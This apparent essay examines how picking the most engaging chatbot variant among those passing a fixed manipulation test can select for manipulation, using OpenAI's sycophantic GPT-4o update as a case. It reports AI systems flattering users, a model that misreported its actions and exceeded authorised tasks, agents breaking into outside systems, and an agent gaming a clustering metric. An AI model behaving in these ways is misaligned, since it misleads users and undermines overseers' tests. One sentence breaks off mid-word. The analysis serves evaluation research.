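# How choosing among many product variants can defeat a fixed manipulation test

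## Product variants, A/B tests and manipulation tests

Companies that run AI products, such as chatbots, usually build many new versions, discard those that fail a set of automated tests, try the rest on small groups of users and release the one that users respond to best. Suppose one of the automated tests is meant to detect manipulation but misses some of it. If manipulation also makes people use the product more, this process will tend to favour manipulative versions that pass the test, even if nobody at the company intends or notices it.

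A variant is any version of the product that the company could release. It may be a newly trained model, or the current model with a new feature, a changed setting or a different system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything). Some variants differ from the current product by a single sentence in the system prompt.

### One release from start to finish

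A hypothetical company has a chat assistant with a few million users. Over a month, its engineers produce 40 variants, a handful of them retrained models and the rest rewritten system prompts. The company runs automated tests on all 40. Each test gives a variant a stored set of prompts and scores the replies, often with a second language model as the judge. Most of the tests look for wrong answers or needless refusals, but one counts manipulative replies. The company has set the pass mark for this test at 2%, so a variant may go forward only if no more than 2% of its replies are classed as manipulative. A test that a variant must pass before release is called a release gate.

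Thirty of the forty variants fail at least one test. The company gives each of the other ten to a random group of 20,000 users and, after a few days, releases the one whose users came back most. The engineers then build the next batch from that variant. The manipulation test is fixed, meaning that its items, scoring and pass mark stay the same across variants and releases. A false pass is a manipulative variant that passes the test.

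Real processes follow this outline loosely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the stages for ChatGPT as they stood in May 2025. The company often tries many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them into one candidate model. The candidate goes through offline evaluations, which use stored data and no live users, then hands-on checks by in-house experts, then safety evaluations. Last comes a trial on a small number of users, in which staff look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. (OpenAI published this account after withdrawing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which had come through the process and turned out to flatter people.)

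Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence for Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*. One of their offline tests uses 63 past conversations in which the tutor gave away the final answer, which it should never do. A new variant has to continue each conversation without repeating the mistake. These tests score a single reply and do not measure how a student would react to it. The team relies mainly on live experiments to judge quality.

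Software can also do the engineers' part. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop in which a program reads conversations from the live product, looks for patterns of failure and writes several improved prompts. These are tested on users alongside the current prompt for about 48 hours. The prompt with the highest next-day return rate becomes the new default, and the loop starts again. Writing a batch of prompts costs about $66 and takes around an hour, so most of each round is spent waiting for data on users' behaviour. A company that ran the loop without pause could still complete about 180 rounds a year.

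### How an A/B test works

The trial on users is an A/B test, an experiment that gives different variants to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. If the company instead offered a new variant to volunteers, it would get its keenest users, who come back often whatever the assistant does. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the variant, so if their results differ by more than chance can explain, the variant is probably the cause.

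Say that 20,000 users keep the current assistant (the control group) and 8,000 of them, or 40.0%, return the next day. Another 20,000 get a new variant, and 8,240 of them return, or 41.2%. The gap is 1.2 percentage points, a rise of 3% relative to the control. Two groups of this size would differ a little even if they had the same assistant. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary if the company repeated the experiment with fresh users, is

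√(0.400 × 0.600 / 20,000 + 0.412 × 0.588 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0049,

or about half a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.2 points. If the two variants were in truth equally good, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about 15 times in 1,000. *SAGE* turns the same information into a probability that the new variant's true return rate is higher than the control's, which here would be about 99%. Most teams would release it.

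Engagement metrics, such as next-day return, session length and the share of thumbs-up ratings, measure how much people use or like a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of conversational models in live use, reports A/B tests for every model update. The main signs of success are two engagement metrics, breadth (how regularly users engage at all) and depth (how much users engage, among those who do).

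Companies usually also watch guardrail metrics, which must not get worse whatever happens to the main metric. Suppose the invented company tracks complaints, and 2.0% of the control group complains, compared with 2.1% of the group with the new variant. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 percentage points. The variant passes because the rise is well within what chance could produce, but the data are also consistent with a true increase in complaints of nearly a fifth.

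Guardrails can also miss problems that nobody thought to measure. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) lists accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions and recurring engagement among the guardrails for Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. These help detect gains that come from, for instance, interrupting programmers more often. Khan Academy's guardrails are the rate of server errors and a count of conversations used to confirm that random assignment worked. These guardrails are sensible for their purposes, but none of them would flag a reply that made someone feel guilty for leaving, and such a reply might even increase recurring engagement.

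A rise in engagement is also hard to interpret. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change what they ask when the model changes, so a variant can raise its average score by drawing people towards requests it handles well, without answering any given request better. Udeshi and colleagues found that two measures of engagement moved in opposite directions when they cut back the guidance that a maths-checking component passed to the tutor. Turns per conversation rose by about 8%, while cognitive engagement, their measure of whether students think for themselves or just ask for the answer, fell by about 18%. Someone who saw only the number of turns would have counted the change as a success. The tutor was not simply worse, since it gave away the final answer far less often, and the team think students responded by asking for it more.

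Defenders of the practice can argue that people resent being manipulated and will eventually leave, so manipulative variants should end up doing worse on the metrics. Most A/B tests are too short to show this directly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, gives a typical range of three days to three months and cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. Short tests are still better guides than their length suggests. At Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 tests.

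The exceptions are what matter here. The workshop's participants thought that reversals between short-run and long-run effects were rare, but they named changes to signals of content quality as one place where they occur. Facebook once removed several quality terms from its ranking system for a random group of users, including the one that demoted clickbait. After a month those users were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week test would have picked the wrong variant. Manipulation by a chatbot seems to me­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

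rit comparison with clickbait more than with a faster page or a new button, though that is an analogy and not a finding.

### How much of this goes on

Sigerson and colleagues estimate that software platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 A/B tests a year. The public figures they collect include more than 25,000 a year at Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta. These figures come from different years, and firms may count experiments differently, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. Microsoft says it runs thousands a month across most of its major products.

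Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives a rare view of every stage from testing to launch. In 2023 the company ran 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side comparisons, both with paid raters. It also ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic, usually starting with 0.1% of people, and launched 4,781 changes, or about one for every 3.5 live experiments.

Comparable counts for AI companies are hard to find, but these companies clearly have the tools to run A/B tests. According to Microsoft Research's *Experimentation Platform* (2020, updated April 2026), Microsoft's testing system is now part of its CoreAI division and serves "every AI builder across the company". On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced the purchase of Statsig, which sells software for A/B testing and for switching features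 on and off for chosen users. OpenAI was already a customer and wrote that Statsig had "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". Statsig's founder was to run product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Bloomberg valued the deal at $1.1 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO*. These sources don't show how many variants of ChatGPT OpenAI considers for a given release, or how much weight it gives engagement when choosing among them.

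### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. Persuasion by evidence and argument leaves the person free to examine the reasons and reject them. For example, if a user asks an assistant whether to renew a subscription, the assistant is persuading if it lists the price and how often the user opened the app last month, but manipulating if it suggests that not renewing would let it down after all they have been through together.

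*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, relates manipulation to deception, coercion and nudging. It treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. For example, the assistant might falsely claim that the price will double tomorrow. Coercion forcibly narrows the person's options, as when the service locks their files until they pay. Nudging changes how the service presents the options, for example by ticking "renew" in advance.

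Their definition also requires that the influence be deliberate, which is awkward for a release gate. A variant may flatter or shame people without anyone planning it, because a phrase in its prompt happened to push it that way and users came back. The effect on the user's reasoning is the same, so it is better for a gate to test how the influence works, regardless of intent.

A variant's propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy is how far it changes what people believe or do. In experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their success. However, their measure of efficacy counts any change of mind after the conversation, including changes that honest arguments produced. A test that counts manipulative replies measures propensity,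 while an A/B test favors whatever works on users, which is closer to efficacy. A variant that manipulates rarely but effectively could therefore pass the manipulation test and win the A/B test.

### Goodhart's law and hidden optimization

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less useful as a guide once people base decisions on it. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example in which a platform finds that, in its past experiments, engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. A team then sends users a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but it no longer correlates with day-60 engagement.

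In the release process, the law applies both to the manipulation test and to the engagement metric, which may start out as a fair sign that people find the assistant useful. A low test score is decent evidence about a variant picked at random. It is weaker evidence about a variant that the company picked for its low score and for having the highest engagement among the low-scoring variants, because manipulation can raise engagement.

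"Hidden optimization" is a fair name for this. To optimize is to search a set of options for the one that scores best. In the invented case, the company does this when it uses the manipulation test and the return rate together to choose which of 40 variants to release, so a different test might have led it to release a different variant. This search happens outside training, the process engineers mostly associate with optimization, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers to raise a score. The test's items never enter the training data, and nobody tunes a model to pass the test.

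For a single release, choosing one variant out of 40 seems to be weak optimization. The choice conveys at most about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40), which is tiny compared with a training run, and the company can only choose among variants its engineers built. These limits are less reassuring when each batch starts from the last winner and when a program can write new candidates every two days.

By 2020, critics of web design were already raising a similar worry about dark patterns, interfaces that benefit a service by leading users into decisions they might not otherwise make. Some dark patterns were deliberate, and A/B tests only refined them. For example, a designer who wants a fake countdown timer to create urgency without panic can try several lengths and see which sells most. But the critics also argued that a team could arrive at a dark pattern without meaning to. In one hypothetical example,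 a team tries a smaller "Sponsored" label on search advertisements and keeps it because clicks go up. The test result doesn't show that some users no longer realised they were clicking on an advertisement. Google did once change its labels in a way that made advertisements harder to tell apart from other results, and reversed the change after a backlash.

The critics proposed also judging each A/B test by at least one long-term measure, such as whether users stay. This is good advice for a shop or a search engine, since people who feel tricked may go elsewhere. It suits a chat assistant less well, because a manipulative tactic there may work by making people reluctant to leave.

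## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best documented example of these problems in a chat assistant is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it the following Monday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Flattery may be merely irritating, but urging an angry person to act at once is closer to manipulation, because it exploits the anger and gives the person no reasons to consider.

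The OpenAI account of the release stages, published on 2 May 2025, also gives what the company called an early assessment of the failure. Six months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported the findings of a New York Times investigation, for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. The article gives much more detail about how the company narrowed many candidates to one.

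### How OpenAI arrived at "HH"

Users' approval first affected the update during training. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to prompts, reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For the April update, the company added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately.

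OpenAI then produced many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. This step is the release gate. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, as well as answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. No deployment test measured sycophancy, so flattery did not hurt a candidate's chances unless it lowered some other score.

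The surviving candidates went into A/B tests, where a version that staff called HH did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. At this stage, the choice among variants that had already passed the offline tests depended on engagement, much as it did for the invented company with its 40 variants.

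In-house experts also tested HH by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language.

The two accounts of this stage differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, though the second account makes it harder to regard the fault as a surprise. The Times also places the vibe check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI lists expert testing before it. If the Times has the order right, the team was objecting to a variant that had already shown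 a measured gain in that test.

OpenAI had both results when it made the final choice. It considered holding back the update solely because of the testers' subjective doubts, but launched it because the users who had tried the model liked it. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the day OpenAI's account appeared, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks (Willison, 2025).

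OpenAI's A/B test of the update was weaker evidence than it looked. The results OpenAI examined included thumbs-up ratings, and the same kind of rating had just helped train the model. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will tend to get them in a test too, whether through better answers or flattery. The test could therefore show that training had worked as intended, but not that the intention was good.

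### The rollback to "GG"

Complaints began almost at once. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

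The A/B test may have been right about what the average user wanted, since the people who complained loudest may not have been typical. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, posted on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, a longer trial might have caught the problem, but one that still counted return visits might have favoured HH just as strongly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a series of updates in early 2025 had increased use of ChatGPT while making it more of a friend and confidant, and that some of the people it harmed came back every day for many hours. Neither account shows that HH's return rate fell after launch.

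OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its responses as more balanced. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic. The Times counts GG among those updates and reports that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

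So the company had gone back to the version that had won the previous round. Rolling back is normal when a new version crashes or runs slowly, since the old one is known to work. It is less safe when nobody was testing for the fault, because the previous version may have it too. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises. But HH was the default for only a few days, so conversations that went on for weeks or months must have been largely with other versions.

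### What the case can and cannot support

OpenAI had no manipulation test in its release process, so this was not a case of a company overfitting one, that is, choosing variants that suited the test's particular items. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of deployment. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so testing for it was already feasible. In the terms used here, sycophancy was a blind spot of the whole set of tests, and more prompts of the existing kinds would not have revealed it.

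We also cannot tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from choosing among variants. OpenAI said training on user feedback was a likely cause because the new signal, together with the other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. According to the Times, the teams that examined HH after the rollback also concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Separating the two effects would require a sycophancy score for every candidate, including those the company discarded. If all the candidates were about as sycophantic as HH, the cause was training, and almost any choice would have led to a similar release. If they varied widely and HH was among the most sycophantic, choosing it through the A/B test made the release more sycophantic.

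Neither account gives such scores, or even the number of candidates. The available evidence points more towards training, partly because GG already had the problem, but it isn't decisive, since GG may have won an A/B test of its own. Both explanations could also be true, because training can produce flattering variants and user trials can then pick the most flattering. The case does establish that a real company used roughly the process described in the previous section, and that it let a good result with users outweigh a warning about the fault that later forced it to withdraw the update.

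OpenAI thought that changes which had looked good individually might together have tipped the model into sycophancy. The changes could have interacted, with memory, for example, strengthening the effect of the new feedback signal. (OpenAI did see memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.) But small, unmeasured effects that added up without interacting would explain the result equally well. Suppose that 5% of the old model's replies were sycophantic and that each of three changes added 2 percentage points. Any one change would raise the rate to 7%, which a tester could easily overlook, while all three would raise it to 11%.

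In either case, a company should test the combined model as well as its parts. OpenAI ran offline evaluations on the final candidate, and the results generally looked good because the evaluations did not test for this fault.

### OpenAI's promises

In its first post, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and would let users choose among several default personalities. In its 2 May account, it said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer a model to volunteers before launch. It also said it would announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

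OpenAI's most demanding promise was about when to stop a launch, the decision that had gone wrong with this update. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for stopping one, and would act on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

This is hard to carry out because testers can be wrong too. Suppose that one variant in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that testers object to 80% of the sycophantic variants and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 variants, they would object to 8 sycophantic ones and 27 sound ones. A company that always obeyed them would hold back more than three sound variants for each sycophantic one. That may still be worth it for a product that 500 million people used each week in April 2025, but product teams might resist. OpenAI had made only five major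 updates of this kind to GPT-4o in a year, too few to estimate how often its testers' doubts are right. The testers turned out to be right about HH, but a case in which a launch went well despite their doubts would probably never have become public.

### Evidence up to late 2026

OpenAI has since adopted tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and the company claims it cut sycophantic replies by more than two-thirds, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. OpenAI has also kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities. Fortune (2026) reports that users of newer models can choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth. These are real changes, but releasing a less sycophantic model doesn't show how OpenAI would act if users preferred a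 more sycophantic one.

The closest thing to a test of the main promise came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Holding it back meant forgoing some improvements. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to stop before finishing them.

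Deception was on the May 2025 list, so in that respect the company did what it had said it would. But the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from tests designed to find such faults, and the news coverage mentions no A/B result in its favour. With HH, the company had to weigh an impression against a measured success with users, which made the model much harder to reject. The circumstances around GPT-6.1 Astra were also unusual. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems in the preceding months, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI's safety overview for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. This is also a formal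 requirement, and it is little evidence of what happens when testers merely dislike a model's personality.

The pressure to raise engagement continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a December memo. Those signals include the one-click ratings that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. The article also reports that the approach had significantly raised daily use on OpenAI's internal dashboards, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with its worst effects. He may be right, and a model can learn from ratings without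 becoming a flatterer. Still, this is probably the clearest public evidence that the method that made the model sycophantic also raised engagement, though it does not show that flattery brought people back.

OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but kept it for paying subscribers after users protested. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, which relays a TechCrunch report. By then only 0.1% of customers, or roughly 800,000 people, used it.

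Outsiders may not always be able to tell when a model has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat interface and through the API (which other software uses to call a model), found that the behaviour of one API endpoint completely reversed within two months. This does not clearly breach OpenAI's promise to announce changes, because the promise covered ChatGPT and not the API.

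Better evidence may come from the courts and regulators. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user engagement and retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that win users' trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these claims. Internal records of launch decisions could show whether testers' dislike of a variant has ever led OpenAI to hold it back even though users liked it.

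## How selection lets manipulative variants through

The GPT-4o case doesn't establish how much harm comes from choosing among variants, but simple arithmetic shows how much that choice alone can cause. The amount depends on how a company uses its test results, and the simplest use, as a filter, does no harm.

### Filtering by a test and training on it

In 2025, AI safety researchers debated whether developers can use a test for bad behaviour without ruining it. One side argued that training on a test ruins it but filtering by it does not. In their example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI system, and 90% of them would produce a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail, but a small change to any failing misaligned system would make it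 pass.

If the developer trains on the test by penalising failure, the training algorithm will probably find the small change that lets misaligned systems pass, and the chance of ending up with an aligned one stays near 10%. The developer can instead save the test for the end, discard any system that fails, and start again with another idea picked at random. Out of 100 systems, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The number of systems discarded along the way doesn't change this chance, because each attempt is a fresh draw and the developer stops at the first pass.

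This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a system is aligned after it passes the test equal the odds before the test, multiplied by how many times likelier an aligned system is to pass than a misaligned one. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

The same reasoning favours release gates. Suppose that 20% of a company's variants are manipulative and the rest are sound, and that the gate passes 10% of the manipulative variants and 90% of the sound ones. (These figures are invented, and the rest of the section uses them.) Out of 100 variants, an average of 2 manipulative variants (false passes) and 72 sound ones get through. A variant picked at random from those that pass is manipulative with probability 2/74, or 2.7%, well below the 20% without the gate.

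If each variant has a 2% chance of being a false pass, the chance that 100 variants include at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. But a company that picks a variant at random will seldom pick a false pass.

A published reply accepted the arithmetic but disputed the advice. Bayes' rule also applies to systems trained on the test, so the developer has to weigh how much training improves the systems against how much it spoils the test. In the running example, if training on the manipulation test cuts the share of manipulative variants from 20% to 10%, but half of those that remain now pass, a random variant that passes has a 5.8% chance of being manipulative, up from 2.7% without training. If training cuts the share to 2% and nine-tenths of those pass, the chance is 2.0%, so the company is better off even though the test no longer helps tell manipulative variants from the others.

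The reply also objected that attempts are rarely independent, because the same people think up all the ideas, and if one is bad the others may be bad for the same reason. Many failures in a batch therefore make it more likely that the variants that pass are manipulative too. With the figures above, the company should expect about 26 failures in 100. If 60 variants fail, the best guess is that 62.5% of the batch was manipulative, and a variant chosen at random from those that passed would have a 15.6% chance of being manipulative.

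The filtering argument holds for product work only if the company draws its variants independently from the same source, tests each one once, uses the score only to pass or fail it, and chooses which passing variant to release for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Product teams routinely break all four conditions. Defenders of filtering conceded that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the best score rather than a bare pass, but they thought this did much less damage than training on a test. That may be true in general, but the damage can be calculated in particular cases.

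### Choosing the most engaging passer

Suppose that, of the variants that pass the manipulation test, the company releases the one that does best in its A/B test. A variant's gain is its effect on the engagement metric, measured in standard deviations of that effect across sound variants. For example, if return rates among sound variants have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a gain of one is half a percentage point.

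We assume that the gains of sound variants follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Manipulation adds one unit, so the gains of manipulative variants follow the same distribution with mean 1. We also assume that, within each type, passing the test is unrelated to gain. The next section covers the evidence on whether manipulation actually raises engagement.

Write Q(t) for the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution exceeds t. A sound variant beats a bar of t units with probability Q(t). A manipulative variant gets one unit from manipulation and needs only t − 1 from other causes, so it beats the bar with probability Q(t − 1). Out of 100 variants, an average of 72 × Q(t) are sound, pass the gate and beat the bar, while 2 × Q(t − 1) are manipulative and do the same. The manipulative share of the variants that clear both hurdles is therefore

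2Q(t − 1) / [2Q(t − 1) + 72Q(t)].

With a bar of 2 units, Q(1) is 0.1587, Q(2) is 0.0228, and the share is 16.2%. The share is 8.0% with a bar of 1 unit and 31.9% with a bar of 3 units. It rises because very few sound variants reach a high bar, so the one-unit head start matters more. A manipulative variant is about 3 times as likely as a sound one to clear a bar of 1 unit, and about 17 times as likely to clear a bar of 3 units.

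Most companies pick the best variant rather than setting a bar in advance, and the more variants they try, the better the best one is likely to be. The table gives the average highest value among 10, 100 and 1,000 draws from the standard normal distribution, which is roughly the effective bar. The last column gives the chance that the most engaging variant to pass the test is manipulative. It accounts for the variants that fail and for the range of gains the winner might have.

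| Variants tried | Average best of that many draws | Chance that the winner is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 31.5% |

With 100 variants, the company is six to seven times as likely to release a manipulative one as it would be if it picked at random from those that passed the manipulation test. With 1,000, it would be less likely to release a manipulative variant if it skipped both tests and picked from all the variants at random, since only 20% of them are manipulative. If engagement tracked manipulation perfectly, the winner among 100 variants would be manipulative whenever at least one manipulative variant had passed the manipulation test, which happens 87% of the time.

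The gate still works in all these cases. Of the variants that beat a two-unit bar, 16.2% are manipulative, but 64% would be without the gate. The gate cuts the odds of manipulation ninefold wherever the bar is set, but once the bar is above about 2.3 units, choosing by engagement raises those odds more than ninefold.

The results depend on how much manipulation adds to a variant's gain. The share at a two-unit bar is 7.5% if manipulation adds half a unit and 27.4% if it adds one and a half. The assumption that passing is unrelated to gain within each type could also be wrong in either direction. Crude manipulation may be easier for the test to detect and more irritating to users, in which case the false passes would be more engaging than manipulative variants in general. Or manipulation subtle enough to pass may be too subtle to bring users back.

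Chance variation in the A/B test weakens the effect. If chance adds as much variation to the measured gains as real differences between variants do, manipulation is worth only about 0.7 of a unit, and the 16.2% falls to 10.7%. Larger A/B tests reduce this chance variation, so a company that runs them measures users' preferences more accurately but also becomes more likely to release manipulative variants.

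### Testing failed variants again

A chat model's replies vary from one run to the next, and so do the verdicts of the language model that judges them. When a promising variant narrowly fails, its engineers may naturally suspect bad luck and run the test again. They are often right; in the running example, 8 of every 26 failures are sound variants.

But retesting helps manipulative variants more than sound ones. Suppose the company allows each variant up to five tries and accepts a single pass. If the tries are independent, a manipulative variant passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, while a sound one is almost certain to pass. Out of 100 variants, the number of sound ones that pass rises from 72 to 80, and the number of manipulative ones that pass rises from 2 to about 8. The manipulative share of passing variants therefore rises from 2.7% to 9.3%. With ten tries it is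 14%, and with unlimited tries every variant eventually passes, so the share returns to 20%.

The two effects also multiply. If the company allows five tries and then requires a gain of more than two units, 42% of the variants that qualify are manipulative.

Retesting does the most damage when the results of each try are independent and variants are close to the pass mark, so that chance decides whether they pass. If a variant passed because the test can't detect its kind of manipulation, or failed because it manipulates in nearly every reply, retesting will give the same result. A company can allow for retries by setting a stricter pass mark or by pooling the results of all the tries, as long as someone counts them.

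### Building on earlier results

When a variant fails, engineers usually try to fix it. For example, an engineer might write a system prompt that makes a companion chatbot mention that it gets lonely, and the test flags the replies. The engineer then changes the prompt so that the chatbot mentions how quiet it has been. The new variant passes, but users feel just as guilty about leaving. The engineer may believe the problem is solved, because the failed test was the only evidence of it.

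In adaptive reuse, a company uses earlier test results to decide what to build or submit next. This brings filtering close to training on the test, which was considered dangerous in the 2025 debate because a small change could make a failing system pass without making it any better. Adding one sentence to a system prompt is such a change, and an engineer can find that sentence about as easily as an algorithm can.

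Suppose the engineers revise all 26 failures in a batch of 100 until each one passes. The 8 sound variants among them stay sound, while the revisions fix 12 of the 18 manipulative ones and only hide the problem in the other 6. Including the 74 variants that passed at first, the company now has 92 sound variants and 8 manipulative ones. This is much better than the original batch, which had 20 manipulative variants, and it supports the reply's claim that using a test to improve systems can be worthwhile. (The reply specifically recommended that developers use test results to learn which ideas to drop.) However, a randomly chosen passing variant is now manipulative 8% of the time rather than 2.7%, and running the test again would not reveal which ones are manipulative, since all 100 pass.

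Manipulation can also carry over from one release to the next when the company builds each batch from the last winner. In the example with 100 variants, the winner of a single round is manipulative 17.8% of the time. If later variants inherit both the manipulation and the ability to pass the test, and never lose either, the chance that the product has become manipulative is 54% after four rounds. Real variants do lose traits, so this estimate is probably too high. But an automated loop like the one in *SAGE* could complete four rounds in little more than a week.

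Automated development has already produced harmless versions of the problem. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran its own experiments to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. One of its targets was coherence, a measure of how well the items in a cluster belonged together. The agent found it could raise the score by making the clusters ever finer, until the deepest levels held single items and the hierarchy was useless. The developers limited the number of levels and added another metric. Still, none of 15 runs, totaling more than 150 iterations, met all three criteria for a usable result, and the developers concluded that the criteria conflicted.

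Anyone who opened that hierarchy could see that it was useless. But a companion chatbot that has learned to avoid the test's wording would seem fine to the people checking it, and its users would come back more often. A later section covers held-out sets and the mathematical limits on how much a company can mislead itself this way.

### Ranking variants by test score

A cautious company might release the variant with the lowest manipulation score instead of the most engaging one. This avoids selecting for engagement but creates a different problem. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for business decisions. If three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, then each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Anyone who picks that option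 and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler 2007) revises it from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart. The decision-maker then picks the best option 73% of the time, so even a method that usually makes the right choice can overstate how good that choice is.

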